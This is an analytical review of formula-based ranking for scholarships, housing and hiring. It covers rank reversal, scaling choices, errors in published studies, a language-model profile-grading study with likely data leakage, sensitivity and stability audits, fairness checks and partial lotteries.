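There is a reasonable case for pool-dependent scaling. If students have taken a new exam and nobody knows how hard it was, a mark of 60 means little by itself, but it is probably a good result if most of the others scored 40. The committee can then learn something about how good everyone else's marks are from a newcomer's mark, and this may justify a change in the order.

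But D doesn't provide that kind of information. The committee already knew what a 3.0 meant, so D's 2.0 gave it no reason to think better of C. Even with the new exam, everyone who took it would be a better comparison group than the students who happened to apply for this scholarship. Using that larger group would account for the exam's difficulty and give C no reason to recruit weak applicants.

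Wang and Triantaphyllou treat reversals as irregularities that a reliable method should avoid. According to *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, Figueira and Roy argue instead that some instability reflects how little purely ordinal data can determine. Their argument has some force for interviews rated "good" or "fair", but it is weaker for grades and incomes, where the committee has exact figures and the formula causes the instability.

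The best defence of min-max is that its weights are meant to refer to the range in the pool. Under swing weighting, a committee might give a weight of 0.6 to moving from the lowest grade in the pool to the highest, and 0.4 to moving from the highest income to the lowest. Those weights are reasonable for that pool, but when D applies, the range of grades more than doubles, so the committee should reconsider them. If it still thinks that one grade point makes up for 6.67 thousand in income, the weights should become 0.76 and 0.24. The scores are then 0.80 for B, 0.76 for A and 0.64 for C, which restores the original order.

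On this view, the mistake was keeping the old weights after the scale had changed. But a committee that has promised to keep its published weights can't revise them for each new pool, so it needs to keep the scale fixed as well.

### What it costs to fix the scale

If the committee sets the end points in advance, each student's weighted-sum score depends only on that student's file, so nobody can change the order of two other students by applying or withdrawing. For TOPSIS, Costa and colleagues point out that the ideal and worst case must also come from the fixed reference values, or they will still change with the applicant pool. García-Cascales and Lamata suggested adding imaginary best and worst applicants to the table, which fixes the scale as long as no real applicant falls outside them.

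The choice of end points can still change who wins. Suppose the committee starts the grade scale at 2.0 instead of 0, perhaps because nobody with a lower grade may apply. One grade point then makes up for 7.5 thousand of income. The scores become 0.75 for B, 0.73 for A and 0.62 for C, so the second award goes to A. Both scales are fixed and seem sensible, so the committee should have a reason for choosing one before it knows who A and C are.

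Theoretical limits are a risky default. Costa and colleagues give the example of a grading system that runs from 0 to 100 but whose actual results lie between 15 and 40. In a weighted sum, those results would span only a quarter of the scale, so grades would count for much less than their weight suggests. Yang proposed using the extreme values from past data, which would be practical for a scholarship that runs every year.

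Eventually, an applicant will fall outside the scale's limits. If the income scale ends at 10 thousand, a family with 12 thousand scores −0.2. The committee could exclude the student, but a high income may not be a good reason for exclusion. It could extend the scale, but that would change everyone else's score and could again reverse rankings. Setting the negative score to 0 is usually simplest. This treats families with 12 and 50 thousand alike, which is easy to defend if neither needs help.

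Caps and minimums can greatly change a ranking. Costa and colleagues tested both on their ten options. When they capped every criterion at 80, an option that scored 150 on one criterion dropped from fourth place to ninth. When they kept the caps and changed only the minimums, another option fell from second place to last among those that still qualified. They describe this as intended, because the decision maker has said what level is good enough. But a committee intends these effects only if it understands what its levels will do, so it would be wise to test them on invented applicants first.

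Some newer methods avoid reversals by design. SPOTIS ranks options by their distance from fixed, user-defined reference points, and Shih and colleagues warn that the results may depend heavily on those points. COMET builds a set of fuzzy rules from experts' judgements about typical cases, so an applicant's result doesn't depend on who else applies. However, the number of cases experts must judge grows rapidly as criteria are added. With three levels for each criterion, two criteria produce nine cases, but the eight criteria in the Turkish study would produce 6,561.

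The weighted product is a simpler solution if the committee scales by division. A new highest grade or lowest income then multiplies everyone's score by the same factor, so the order of the existing applicants can't change. C scores 0.854, B 0.734 and A 0.644, and they stay in that order if D or E applies. Min-max scaling removes this protection because it gives 0 to the worst value in each column. Five of Edalatpanah's eight suppliers had at least one such 0, so the product gave all five a total of 0. Even with division, the income formula fails when a family has no income, which was the case for at least two families in the Turkish study.

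## How well have these rankings been tested on real applicants?

Researchers have run these formulas on many real applications but have rarely checked what happened to the applicants afterwards. Most studies check that the software runs or that two methods give similar rankings. A few compare the ranking with a committee's own choices.

The measures of success vary so much that the results are hard to compare. Evendi and Zulfan (2026), in *Sistem Pendukung Keputusan Seleksi Penerima Beasiswa Menggunakan Metode Hibrid Fuzzy-AHP dan MOORA*, review five earlier systems for selecting students. They cite 92% accuracy for one, and for the others a consistency ratio of 0.06, a short computing time, 85% user satisfaction and a correlation of 0.89. Consistency, computing time and user satisfaction don't measure whether a system picks the right students.

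### Working software and wrong sums

Evendi and Zulfan's study ranked 20 pupils for ten scholarships at an Islamic primary school in Batam, Indonesia. The six criteria were marks, parental income, number of dependent children, non-academic achievement, attendance and behaviour. One decision-maker compared the criteria, and fuzzy AHP turned the comparisons into weights. The MOORA method then added up each pupil's weighted scores on the other five criteria, subtracted the weighted score for income, and ranked the pupils by the result. The system passed all ten software tests, such as rejecting a wrong password and downloading a PDF, and matched an Excel calculation to within 0.0001.

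However, the printed results don't follow from the printed inputs. The decision-maker judged the number of dependent children twice as important as non-academic achievement, but the study reports a weight of 0.0855 for both. The study's formulas, which are those of extent analysis, give weights of about 0.10 and 0, so non-academic achievement should have had no effect on the ranking.

The pupils' scores can't be right either. With 20 pupils, vector normalisation keeps the average value on any criterion at or below 1/√20, or 0.224. The benefit criteria have a combined weight of 0.754, so the average score can't exceed 0.169, even if no family has any income. The published scores average 0.191. Perhaps the spreadsheet repeated the software's mistake, or the tables come from a different calculation. In either case, a parent could not check the ranking.

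Evendi and Zulfan also see a clear separation between the tenth pupil, who gets a scholarship, and the eleventh, who goes on the reserve list. The gap is 0.0033, smaller than the average of 0.0043 between neighbouring winners.

An error changed the winner in *Beyond the CV* (Umanah, Nursal and colleagues, 2026). Two decision-makers at a Malaysian engineering consultancy rated three internship candidates in words on five criteria, and fuzzy TOPSIS ranked them. The first criterion, "demographic", covers gender and age and has a higher weight than academic background. The third candidate won with a closeness coefficient of 0.621, ahead of the second with 0.586 and the first with 0.425. But one of the third candidate's distances appears as 0.567, while the preceding table gives 0.006. Correcting that number lowers the third candidate's coefficient to 0.39, which is last place, and the second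 candidate wins. The second candidate also wins when the whole calculation is redone from the verbal ratings, which removes two earlier errors as well. The coefficients are then 0.61 for the second candidate, 0.53 for the third and 0.36 for the first.

The study also concludes that behavioural and organisational abilities matter more than academic factors alone. But nobody measured how well any intern worked, and the weights had already fixed how much each ability counted.

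*Determining Scholarship Recipients Among Students of UiTM Perlis* (Zuraimi, 2021), an undergraduate project at Universiti Teknologi MARA in Malaysia, used Excel to rank 30 students by family income, grade average, number of dependants and participation in university activities. Closeness coefficients ranged from 0.1960 to 0.6948, and the ten students with 0.5 or more qualified for a scholarship. Zuraimi concludes that the method will reduce mistakes compared with manual selection, but does not report how many mistakes either approach made.

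The cut-off of 0.5 is also less of a fixed pass mark than it looks. If the method takes its ideal and worst cases from the applicant pool, as ordinary TOPSIS does, a new applicant could change how many of the others qualify.

### Comparing one method with another

Arslantaş and colleagues judged their methods for the Turkish charity by the overlap between two lists. The printed lists share nine names, whereas two random lists of 23 names from 335 would share one or two. But the other 14 students on each list would lose their scholarships under the other method. One student came fifth under the weighted sum but isn't on the TOPSIS list, with a TOPSIS score 0.005 below that of the student in 22nd place.

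Arslantaş and colleagues prefer TOPSIS on the intuition that closeness to an ideal is worth considering. Their practical advice, to interview everyone who appears on either list, is better than this argument. The choice of method then matters less, because neither method can exclude a student whom the other lists.

The housing study uses a weaker standard of success. Rasoanaivo and Zaraté conclude that AHP, the weighted sum and PROMETHEE were each able to rank the students, but any formula that gives every student a score can do that. They also warn that AHP would be hard to use for the 78 law students, since comparing them in pairs takes 3,003 judgements for each criterion. Even among the 26 computer science students, PROMETHEE puts three in joint seventh place, so a university with eight rooms would need another way to choose between them.

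*The selection of multiattribute decision making methods for scholarship student selection* (Yeh, 2003) addresses the disagreement between methods by comparing a plain total, the weighted sum, the weighted product and TOPSIS, using criteria such as community service, leadership, maturity and communication skills. A companion paper, *A problem-based selection of multi-attribute decision-making methods*, describes one way to choose between such methods. It measures how sensitive each method's ranking is to each criterion's weight, then compares these sensitivities with the criteria's entropies, which reflect how much the applicants differ on each criterion. The method with the closest match is preferred.

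This gives a committee a definite rule for choosing a method, which most comparisons don't offer. But the rule relies on the same debatable assumption as entropy weights, and the preferred method could also change with the applicant pool.

Other studies rely on checks built into the method. Akilli and Ipekci Cetin (2020), in *Selection of Scholarship Students in Higher Education with VIKOR Method*, ranked 200 applicants at Akdeniz University in Turkey on 15 criteria. Six academics from the scholarship committee scored the importance of the criteria. Having a martyr in the family got the highest weight, 0.138, followed by having a disabled family member. Grades weren't among the criteria.

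VIKOR combines an applicant's total weighted shortfall from the best values in the pool with their largest single shortfall, and this study gave the two parts equal weight. The student who finished first was 25th on total shortfall, and the student with the smallest total finished third. The method then checks whether the winner's lead is at least 1/199, or 0.005, and whether the winner also leads on one of the two parts. The winner passed both checks, with a lead of 0.014. These checks concern only first place, so they don't help a committee with several scholarships decide who should get the last one.

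### From demonstration to use

| Study | Applicants | Criteria | Source of the weights | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arslantaş and colleagues | 335 for 23 scholarships | 8 | Nine experts | Overlap between two lists |
| Rasoanaivo and Zaraté | 26 for student rooms | 5, after six minimum conditions | AHP, judges not named | Each method produced a ranking |
| Akilli and Ipekci Cetin | 200 for scholarships | 15 | Six committee academics | VIKOR's own checks |
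| Evendi and Zulfan | 20 for ten scholarships | 6 | One decision-maker | Software tests and a match with Excel |
| Umanah and colleagues | 3 for an internship | 5 | Two decision-makers and earlier literature | A ranking and one test of the weights |

None of these five papers reports that an institution used the ranking to award a scholarship, room or internship. The Indonesian school's system is the closest to deployment, since it is a working web application with a database and accounts for staff. The housing system is a prototype, and the other three studies are demonstrations on applicants' data.

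Akilli and Ipekci Cetin describe the clearest case of real use, which comes from earlier work. In 2016, Çakır ranked 448 students who had applied for part-time jobs at a faculty of Adnan Menderes University, and the top 50 were invited to an interview. The ranking decided who was interviewed but didn't make the final choice. The other 398 applicants were rejected at that stage, so a mistake in the formula could have kept a suitable student from getting the job.

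### A language model that grades the profiles

In these studies, people enter the marks and ratings that the formula combines. Hoque, Karim and colleagues (2026) automate that step too in *When LLM meets Fuzzy-TOPSIS for Personnel Selection through Automated Profile Analysis*. DistilRoBERTa, a language model that is small by current standards (82 million parameters), grades software engineers' LinkedIn profiles, and fuzzy TOPSIS turns the grades into a ranking.

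The researchers collected 100 profiles and divided each into skills, experience, education and the "About" section, where people describe themselves. Each part had a score from 1 to 5, which the researchers merged into three grades: Poor (1 or 2), Fair (3) and Excellent (4 or 5). They then trained the model to predict the grade from the text. Three experts compared the criteria in pairs, which gave weights of 0.60 for skills, 0.20 for experience, 0.15 for education and 0.05 for the "About" section. The paper doesn't include the comparisons or a consistency ratio.

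The model's reported accuracy is 91% for experience and education, 87% for skills and 99% for the "About" section, which counts least in the ranking. Its accuracy is therefore lowest on skills, the criterion that counts most. On experience, it also correctly identified only 36% of the Fair texts. This could matter a lot, because a cut-off may well fall among middling candidates.

These figures probably overstate how well the model would grade someone new. A hundred profiles are too few for this kind of training, so the researchers used synonyms, paraphrases and added context to produce 10,000 texts for each part. They also repeated some texts to balance the three grades. They describe doing this before dividing the texts into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so the test set probably contains copies or rewordings of training texts.

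Each profile has about 100 versions, so a random split would put around 80 of them in the training data and ten in the test data. The model could then get a test text right by matching it to another version of the same profile in the training data. The researchers could have prevented this by keeping all the versions of a profile in the same set, but they don't mention doing so. The 2,213 texts in each test set come from at most 100 people.

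The model's accuracy was 27% without the added texts, lower than the 33% expected from random guessing among three grades, and 91% with them. Hoque and colleagues attribute the improvement to a wider range of language in the training data. Overlap between the training and test data could also explain it, and we can't separate the two explanations using their results. A better test would divide the 100 people into training and test sets first, then create new versions of only the training profiles. That would leave ten people in the test set, so one wrong grade would change the accuracy by ten percentage points.

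The main text says that three senior professionals evaluated each profile, but according to the appendix, one expert scored all the profiles and the other two only approved the scoring guide beforehand. If the appendix is right, the model learned to imitate one expert's scoring, and the test measured how well it did so. The paper doesn't report how often two experts would give a profile the same score.

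The few printed scores also don't fit the guide well. The guide gives a 4 for two to five years of relevant experience, but one software engineer with two years and eight months of experience got a 2, and another with two years and seven months got a 3. Some of that time may not have counted as relevant, but a reader can't tell whether it did.

**The ranking.** Hoque and colleagues compare three lists: one that experts made directly, one from TOPSIS using human scores, and one from fuzzy TOPSIS using the model's grades. These are the positions of the experts' top ten candidates:

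| Experts' ranking | TOPSIS on human scores | Fuzzy TOPSIS on the model's grades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 13 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |

The lists are broadly similar, and a company that wanted ten people would find eight of the experts' ten in the automated top ten. A company with one job would hire a different person from each list. (The text names one candidate as first on both TOPSIS lists, but the printed lists have different people in first place, and neither is the person named.)

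The experts' favourite comes seventh even when TOPSIS uses human scores, so the language model can't be the main reason for the drop. The experts may have valued something outside the four criteria, given skills less weight than the formula does, or misjudged this candidate, and the three lists don't show which.

The paper nevertheless reports a mean average precision of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Average precision is higher when a list puts good choices ahead of bad ones, but the order of the good choices among themselves doesn't affect it. If the experts' top five all count as good, the automated list scores 1, because its top five are the same people. If only the experts' first choice counts, the score is 0.2. Hoque and colleagues don't say which candidates they counted as good, so a company can learn very little from the 0.99 about whether it would hire the right person.

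Their cosine similarity of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, because this measure tends to be high whenever all the numbers are positive. Even the ranks from 1 to 10 and the same ranks in reverse have a cosine similarity of 0.57.

The researchers haven't tested the system in real recruitment or across demographic groups, and they leave both for future work. They therefore have no evidence yet for their claims that it reduces prejudice and offers "unbiased solutions."

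### When the committee is the answer key

Nobody has a list of the students who truly deserved a scholarship, so researchers often use the committee's own choices as the answer key.

In *Penerapan Metode TOPSIS dalam Penentuan Kelayakan Penerima Beasiswa KIP*, Handayani, Azim and Hakim used TOPSIS with 16 criteria to rank 940 applicants for a government scholarship at an Indonesian university, then compared the ranking with data on the actual recipients. This is a more demanding test than checking that the software runs, because the formula could have failed it. But they used a formula because manual selection may be subjective and miss the right students. If so, the list of actual recipients may contain the mistakes that the formula should correct.

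Suppose a committee gives out 20 scholarships and five go to the wrong students. A formula that picks the same 20 students agrees with the committee perfectly but repeats all five mistakes. A formula that picks only 15 of them may have corrected the five mistakes or replaced five good choices with bad ones, and the rate of agreement is 75% either way.

The problem is worse if the committee also designed the formula. The Turkish charity's board helped choose the criteria and set the points for family situation and field of study. If the formula's ranking then matched the board's, that might only mean the board had described its preferences accurately.

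Agreement is still useful for some purposes. A committee that trusts its judgement but has too many files to read may want a formula that imitates it, and agreement measures how well the formula does that. A formula also applies the same rule to the last file as to the first, which a tired committee might not do. If a formula puts someone last whom every member considers outstanding, the disagreement is worth investigating. But agreement with a committee said to be biased doesn't prove that the formula is fair.

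Some studies don't identify the ranking they use as a reference. *A Fuzzy Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Model for Ranking Grant Projects* (Sharkadi, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.93 for a fuzzy model, compared with 0.81 for AHP and 0.72 for a weighted sum. It doesn't say which ranking all three were compared with, so readers can't tell what the fuzzy model was better at reproducing.

### Tests that would tell a committee more

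The easiest improvement would be to measure repeatability. A committee could give the same files to a second panel, without showing it the first panel's ratings, and count how many awards changed. If the winners depend on who reads the files, the committee can hardly defend small differences in score. The test wouldn't show which panel was right.

Umanah and colleagues already have the data for a small test of this kind. Their two decision-makers gave the same rating in only one of 15 cases. In five cases they were at least three steps apart on a seven-step scale, and one rated a candidate's interpersonal skills "Good" while the other rated them "Very Poor". They even disagreed about gender and age, where one rated a candidate "Good" and the other "Medium Poor", although they presumably had the same facts. A simple weighted sum of the typical values puts the first candidate at the top using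 the first decision-maker's ratings and at the bottom using the second's. Averaging the ratings hides this disagreement, which probably matters more to the candidates than the choice between fuzzy and ordinary numbers.

Later outcomes are more informative for jobs than for scholarships. A company could ask supervisors who haven't seen the scores to assess each intern's work, then check whether higher-scoring interns did better. But it would learn nothing about the people it rejected, who might have done better still. The company could fill a few places by lottery from the middle of the list to see how some lower-ranked candidates perform.

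For a scholarship based partly on need, graduation rates could be misleading. A formula that favoured well-off students with excellent grades might produce high graduation rates while giving money to people who would have graduated anyway. The charity could instead estimate each applicant's unmet need (costs minus resources) and calculate how much of the total the scholarships would cover under each ranking. It could also ask recipients later whether they had been able to work fewer hours or stay enrolled.

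Effects on different groups need a separate check, because a ranking can look accurate overall and still be unfair to some people. Hoque and colleagues could compare the model's errors for men and women, or for people writing in their first and second languages. A model that rewards a "persuasive, confident summary", as the scoring guide does, might underrate good engineers who write plainly. But with only 100 profiles, some groups would be too small to compare reliably.

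Institutions could also count how many applicants appeal and how many succeed. Unlike a correlation, a successful appeal identifies a specific mistake, such as a misread income or a missing certificate. But a low number of appeals may not mean there were few mistakes, since rejected applicants may not know enough about the decision to challenge it. A committee could better estimate the error rate by having someone independent review a random sample of rejected files, including those of applicants who never appealed.

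## How can an outsider audit a ranking?

An independent reviewer can re-examine a rejected application only if the institution has kept enough records to reconstruct the ranking. The weights and the final list aren't enough, because nearly every step of the calculation involves a choice that could change who receives an award.

### What the institution has to keep

| Item | What an auditor can't tell without it |
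|---|---|
| Raw data for every applicant, including rejected ones | Whether any score is right, if the scale depends on the pool |
| Rule for missing data | Whether a blank income counted as zero, which would make the family look like the poorest |
| Criteria and their direction | Whether a higher family income helped or hurt |
| Weights and their origin | Who judged grades more important than need, and how the institution combined their answers |
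| Scaling formula and end points | How much income one grade point made up for |
| Word scale | Whether "High" meant 0.7 or 0.9 |
| Defuzzification rule | Why one of two close applicants came out ahead |
| Tie rule | Who got the last place when several applicants had the same score |
| Software version and settings | Whether "TOPSIS" meant vector or min-max scaling |
| Manual changes | Which names somebody added, removed or moved after the calculation, and why |

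The institution should also date each choice, so that an auditor can tell whether the committee made it before or after seeing the applications.

Even a short record can be enough for a useful check. NASA's manual on space habitats includes the astronauts' marks as well as the final order, so Mazurek and Calvo could work out that the two features they studied swap places when each mark is worth somewhere between 3 and 4.

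A scholarship office can't publish its whole record, which would include family incomes and parents' deaths. It can give the full record to an auditor in confidence and publish a summary for everyone else.

### Recalculating and changing the weights

The auditor should rebuild the calculation from the raw files, because reusing the institution's spreadsheet would repeat any mistakes in it. Redoing the calculation in the Malaysian internship study changed the winner, so this step can matter more than any sophisticated test.

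Once the published ranking checks out, the auditor can vary the weights. Students A, B and C, who are competing for two awards, have grade averages of 3.9, 3.7 and 3.0 and monthly family incomes of 6, 4 and 2 thousand. With fixed scales from 0 to 4 and from 0 to 10 thousand, and a weight of w for grades, their scores are:

- A: 0.975w + 0.4(1 − w)
- B: 0.925w + 0.6(1 − w)
- C: 0.75w + 0.8(1 − w)

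Two students change places at the weight w where their scores are equal. For A and C, this happens when 0.225w = 0.4(1 − w), so w = 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.533 for B and C, and 0.80 for A and B.

| Weight for grades | Order | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.533 | C, B, A | C, B |
| 0.533 to 0.64 | B, C, A | B, C |
| 0.64 to 0.80 | B, A, C | B, A |
| Above 0.80 | A, B, C | A, B |

B gets an award whatever the weight. Only the choice between A and C depends on it, and A would replace C if the committee's weight of 0.6 were just 0.04 higher. A can therefore ask the committee why it chose 0.6 rather than 0.65.

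Suppose the committee admits that any weight from 0.5 to 0.7 would have been equally defensible. Counting how much of that range produces each result gives:

| Student | First | Second | Third | Gets an award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| B | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| C | 17% | 53% | 30% | 70% |

This is a small case of stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). An auditor can do it by hand with two criteria, but with eight, a computer draws thousands of random sets of weights, ranks the applicants under each set, and counts how often each applicant takes each place. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, call these frequencies rank acceptability indices. They also describe the central weight vector, which is the average of all the weights that put a given applicant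 first. Within the committee's range, the average grade weight is 0.62 when B comes first and 0.52 when C does. A never comes first, so A has no central weight vector.

SMAA can also show how often one option beats another, as *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) does for country rankings. In our example, C beats A 70% of the time, and B always beats A. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) describes a version for criteria that have an order but no exact values. This version could suit interviews rated "good" or "fair", because the auditor wouldn't have to trust one table of numbers.

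However, SMAA needs an assumption about how likely each set of weights is, as *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) makes explicit. If 0.6 is the most likely weight and likelihood falls linearly to zero at 0.5 and 0.7, C's chance of an award rises from 70% to 82%. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, C's chance is 64%, although C then comes first twice as often as B. These percentages reflect the committee's uncertainty about its own weights, not the probability that C deserves the money.

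### Stable rankings

*On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) proposes a single figure for the whole list, its stability, which is the share of possible weights that produce exactly that order. If only a small share produces the published order, somebody may have chosen the weights to get that result. Different weights can put A, B and C in four orders, and the committee's order, B, C, A, is the least stable. It comes from 11% of the weights between 0 and 1, or 13% if stability is measured by angle, as in the paper.

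Asudeh and colleagues tested the idea on CSMetrics, which ranks computer science institutions on two measures of citations. Changing the balance between the measures produced 336 different orders of the top 100 institutions, and the website's default order was the 108th most stable. Cornell was 11th in the default order but 10th in the most stable one. The researchers take this as a sign of instability, but it is weak evidence of cherry-picking. The default order is in the top third for stability, and 0.32% of the possible weightings produce it, which is about average.

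They also found that FIFA's ranking of national football teams wasn't among the 100 most stable orders, even among weights very close to FIFA's own. They concluded that FIFA shouldn't rely on the ranking for decisions such as World Cup seeding. But their measure counts a swap between the 99th and 100th teams the same as a change of leader, and with 100 teams and four criteria, some pair will almost always swap when the weights change.

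*The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) helps to fix this problem by letting the user decide which changes matter and giving partial credit for rankings that are close to the original. In one example, the top ten applicants are admitted and the top three get scholarships. Swapping first and second place changes nothing, swapping third and fourth changes who gets a scholarship, and swapping tenth and eleventh changes who is admitted. For A, B and C, the exact order has a stability of 11%, but B and C both get awards under 64% of the weights.

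The difference can be much larger in real lists. Chen and Jagadish took 500 universities from the QS rankings, started from equal weights and made more than a million small random changes to them. The top 100 contained the same 100 universities only 7.05% of the time, but on average 98.36 of the original 100 stayed. A funder choosing 100 scholars might be satisfied with that average, but the one or two who lost their places would want to know how close they had been.

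Asudeh and colleagues suggest that an organisation could choose the most stable ranking within the range of weights it finds acceptable. This is risky advice for a scholarship. If the committee found every weight acceptable, it would have to put C first merely because C comes first under more of them. Chen and Jagadish say that stability measures robustness and doesn't determine which ranking is best. Another reason for caution is that the most stable rankings in Asudeh and colleagues' simulations came from data with strongly correlated criteria. If grades, school prestige and extracurricular activities all reflect family wealth, richer students will tend to win under almost any weights, so the ranking could be very stable but very unfair.

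### Changing the scale, the pool and the data

The 70% for C assumes that the grade scale starts at 0. If it starts at 2.0, A overtakes C at a grade weight of 0.47 instead of 0.64, so C gets no award at any weight from 0.5 to 0.7. Varying the weights and the scale together is safer, because an auditor who varied only the weights would report that C usually wins.

If the scale depends on the pool, the auditor should also check for rank reversal by removing applicants one at a time, rerunning the ranking and noting which awards change. The Turkish charity's 335 applicants would require 335 extra runs, which a computer could finish in seconds.

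Errors in the data need a separate test. *Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell, 2026) measures how far one applicant's own data can change before that applicant moves more than a chosen number of places. This test can give a very different result from the weight test. In one of the paper's examples, each of ten items is slightly better than the next on every attribute. No change of weights can alter the order, but small changes to an item's data can move it. Each item's stability is therefore at most 0.08 out of 1 unless the chosen number of places is large.

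Campbell also looks for "dense regions", groups whose members score so similarly that small changes reorder them. In CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments, the top four were clearly separated from the rest. Georgia Tech was fifth, but would have been eighth with one fewer adjusted publication in systems research.

For the three students, the auditor can use this test to decide which documents to check first. A scored 0.025 below C, and a difference of a thousand in monthly income changes a score by 0.04, so an income error of 625 would close the gap. If C's family really earns 2,700 a month instead of 2,000, A should have received the second award. A mistake in A's grades couldn't have changed the result, because even a perfect 4.0 would give A only 0.76, below C's 0.77.

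### How equal weights can produce unequal outcomes

A formula can treat every application identically and still favour one group. Pelegrina and Pelissari illustrate this with 100 invented candidates in two groups of 50. Two criteria, such as technical competence and academic performance, have the same distribution in both groups. On the third, perhaps university prestige, one group scores 0.3 higher on average, regardless of merit.

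Even when prestige has the same weight as each of the other two criteria, the favoured group's average total is 0.1 higher. This is a large advantage because totals within each group typically vary by only about 0.06. If the scores follow a bell curve, as they do in the example, the other group can expect about one in 40 of the top-ten places, even though it is just as good on two of the three criteria.

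An auditor can start by comparing the share of each group that wins, a test known as statistical parity. The test is unreliable when numbers are small. If ten awards went at random to a pool split evenly between two groups, a given group would get three or fewer about one time in six. Combining several years of results would help. A gap isn't always a fault, since a need-based scholarship should favour poorer families. To find the cause of a gap, the auditor can drop one criterion at a time and see who would have won, then ask whether the criterion behind the gap measures something the award is meant to reward.

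The ratings may also be biased. If interviewers give lower marks to students with a regional accent, the ranking will be unfair even if every later step is correct. The auditor could ask a second panel to rate interview transcripts without names, then compare the two sets of ratings by group.

Pelegrina and Pelissari propose changing SMAA to count simulated rankings more heavily when their group outcomes are more equal. In their invented data, this moved more candidates from the disadvantaged group into the top ten. It also reduced the biased criterion's average weight in the simulations that ranked each leading candidate first. But the method can rank a candidate below someone who is no better on any criterion, which the researchers accept for the sake of fairness. It also adjusts the influence of each set of weights according to who wins under it. If prestige is a poor measure of merit,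 a committee would find it easier to defend removing it as a criterion before anyone applies.

### A label for the public

Most applicants will never run these tests. Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018), in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*, argue that the burden should fall on whoever produced the ranking, much as food companies have to list their ingredients. Their web tool, Ranking Facts, generates a label with several parts:

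- The recipe lists the criteria and weights in the formula.
- The ingredients are the attributes most closely associated with a high rank, whether or not they are in the formula.
- Other parts report stability, fairness to chosen groups, and the diversity of the top ten compared with the whole list.

The recipe, meaning the factors in the formula, can differ from the ingredients, the factors that most affect the result. In a ranking of computer science departments, average scores on the GRE, an admissions test, were in the formula but had little effect on the result, because the top ten had much the same scores as everyone else. The label also showed that the top ten were all large departments. A similar label might have exposed the problem with the Turkish charity's income scores.

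A scholarship ranking would need a slightly different label. Yang and colleagues judge stability by how steeply scores fall across the top ten and across the whole list, and in their example a slope of 0.25 or less counts as unstable. With 23 scholarships, the most useful figures would be the score gap between the 23rd and 24th applicants and the smallest change in weights or data that would reverse their order.

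### When defensible choices disagree

If the committee can't explain why grades should have a weight of 0.6 rather than 0.65, it has no good reason to prefer C to A. It still has only one award left, and it could respond in several ways.

**Bands.** The committee could treat students with similar scores as equal. The US National Research Council did something similar for doctoral programmes by giving each a range of possible ranks. But who gets an award can depend on where the bands start. The scores are 0.795 for B, 0.770 for C and 0.745 for A. If a band is 0.03 wide and starts from the top score, B and C share it and both get awards. If it starts from the bottom score, C and A share it and have to compete for the second award.

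The committee could declare a rule for near-ties. Choosing the poorer student would favour C, while choosing the student with better grades would favour A. Such a rule is easy to apply and check, but it gives one criterion extra weight among close applicants, so the committee should justify the rule and publish it before the deadline. Software often needs a tie rule too, and Asudeh and colleagues break ties by item number. That is harmless in an experiment, but in a scholarship it could favour the applicant with the lower file number.

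A second interview makes sense if it could reveal something new, such as a recent job loss in A's family. If the panel only rereads the same files, it will probably just find reasons for a preference it already has. The interviewers should record their reasons before they see the scores.

**A lottery.** The committee could draw lots between A and C and admit that it has run out of reasons.

### Partial lotteries in research funding

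Many research funders use partial lotteries, in which assessments determine who enters the draw. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) lists several, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, the Volkswagen Foundation, the British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council. Usually, the funder accepts the best proposals, rejects the weakest and draws lots among the rest. Supporters say this makes decisions near the cut-off less arbitrary, encourages riskier research and limits reviewers' favouritism. It may also save time. The UK Metascience Unit says panellists can "agree to disagree" about similar proposals and leave the choice to chance.

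There is less evidence that lotteries deliver these benefits. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luebber and colleagues, which found that a lottery in a German funding line was associated with more female representation and lower estimated costs. That lottery came before peer review, so a committee can't infer from it what would happen if it drew lots only among near-equals after assessing everyone. The association also doesn't prove that the lottery caused these differences. Goldberg and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether their own design would reduce deliberation or seem more legitimate to applicants.

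Some funders draw lots among all proposals that meet a minimum standard. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), by the same three researchers, criticises this design, partly because a weaker proposal can beat a clearly stronger one. If A, B and C all met the standard and drew lots for two awards, B would miss out a third of the time, even though it earns an award under every possible weight. Giving B one award and drawing lots between A and C for the other avoids this.

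A lottery can also create new jumps in the chance of selection at the edges of the middle group. In one example from Goldberg and colleagues, raising a single review by one point moves a proposal from certain rejection into the draw, giving it a one-in-three chance and reducing the chances of the two proposals already there from a half to a third. When the researchers applied two existing lottery designs to real review scores from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, a one-point change in one review could shift a paper's chance of selection by more than 0.3. This is a worst case, because they searched for the most damaging change, but it might well apply to a rejected applicant.

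Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, raises an applicant's chance of an award steadily with their score, from 0% for the weakest to 100% for the strongest. Suppose each extra 0.01 in score adds 20 percentage points. B is then certain of an award, C has a 75% chance and A has a 25% chance. If the committee discovers that A's family income is 5,500 rather than 6,000, A's chance rises to 45%. Under the usual design, the same correction could raise A's chance from zero to 50%.

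But somebody still has to choose how steeply the chances rise. At 40 percentage points per 0.01, C is certain to win. A smooth lottery can also conflict with the principle that a clearly better applicant should never lose to a worse one. If the committee trusts even tiny differences in score, it must follow the ranking exactly to satisfy that principle, and a small change near the cut-off can then move a whole award from one applicant to another.

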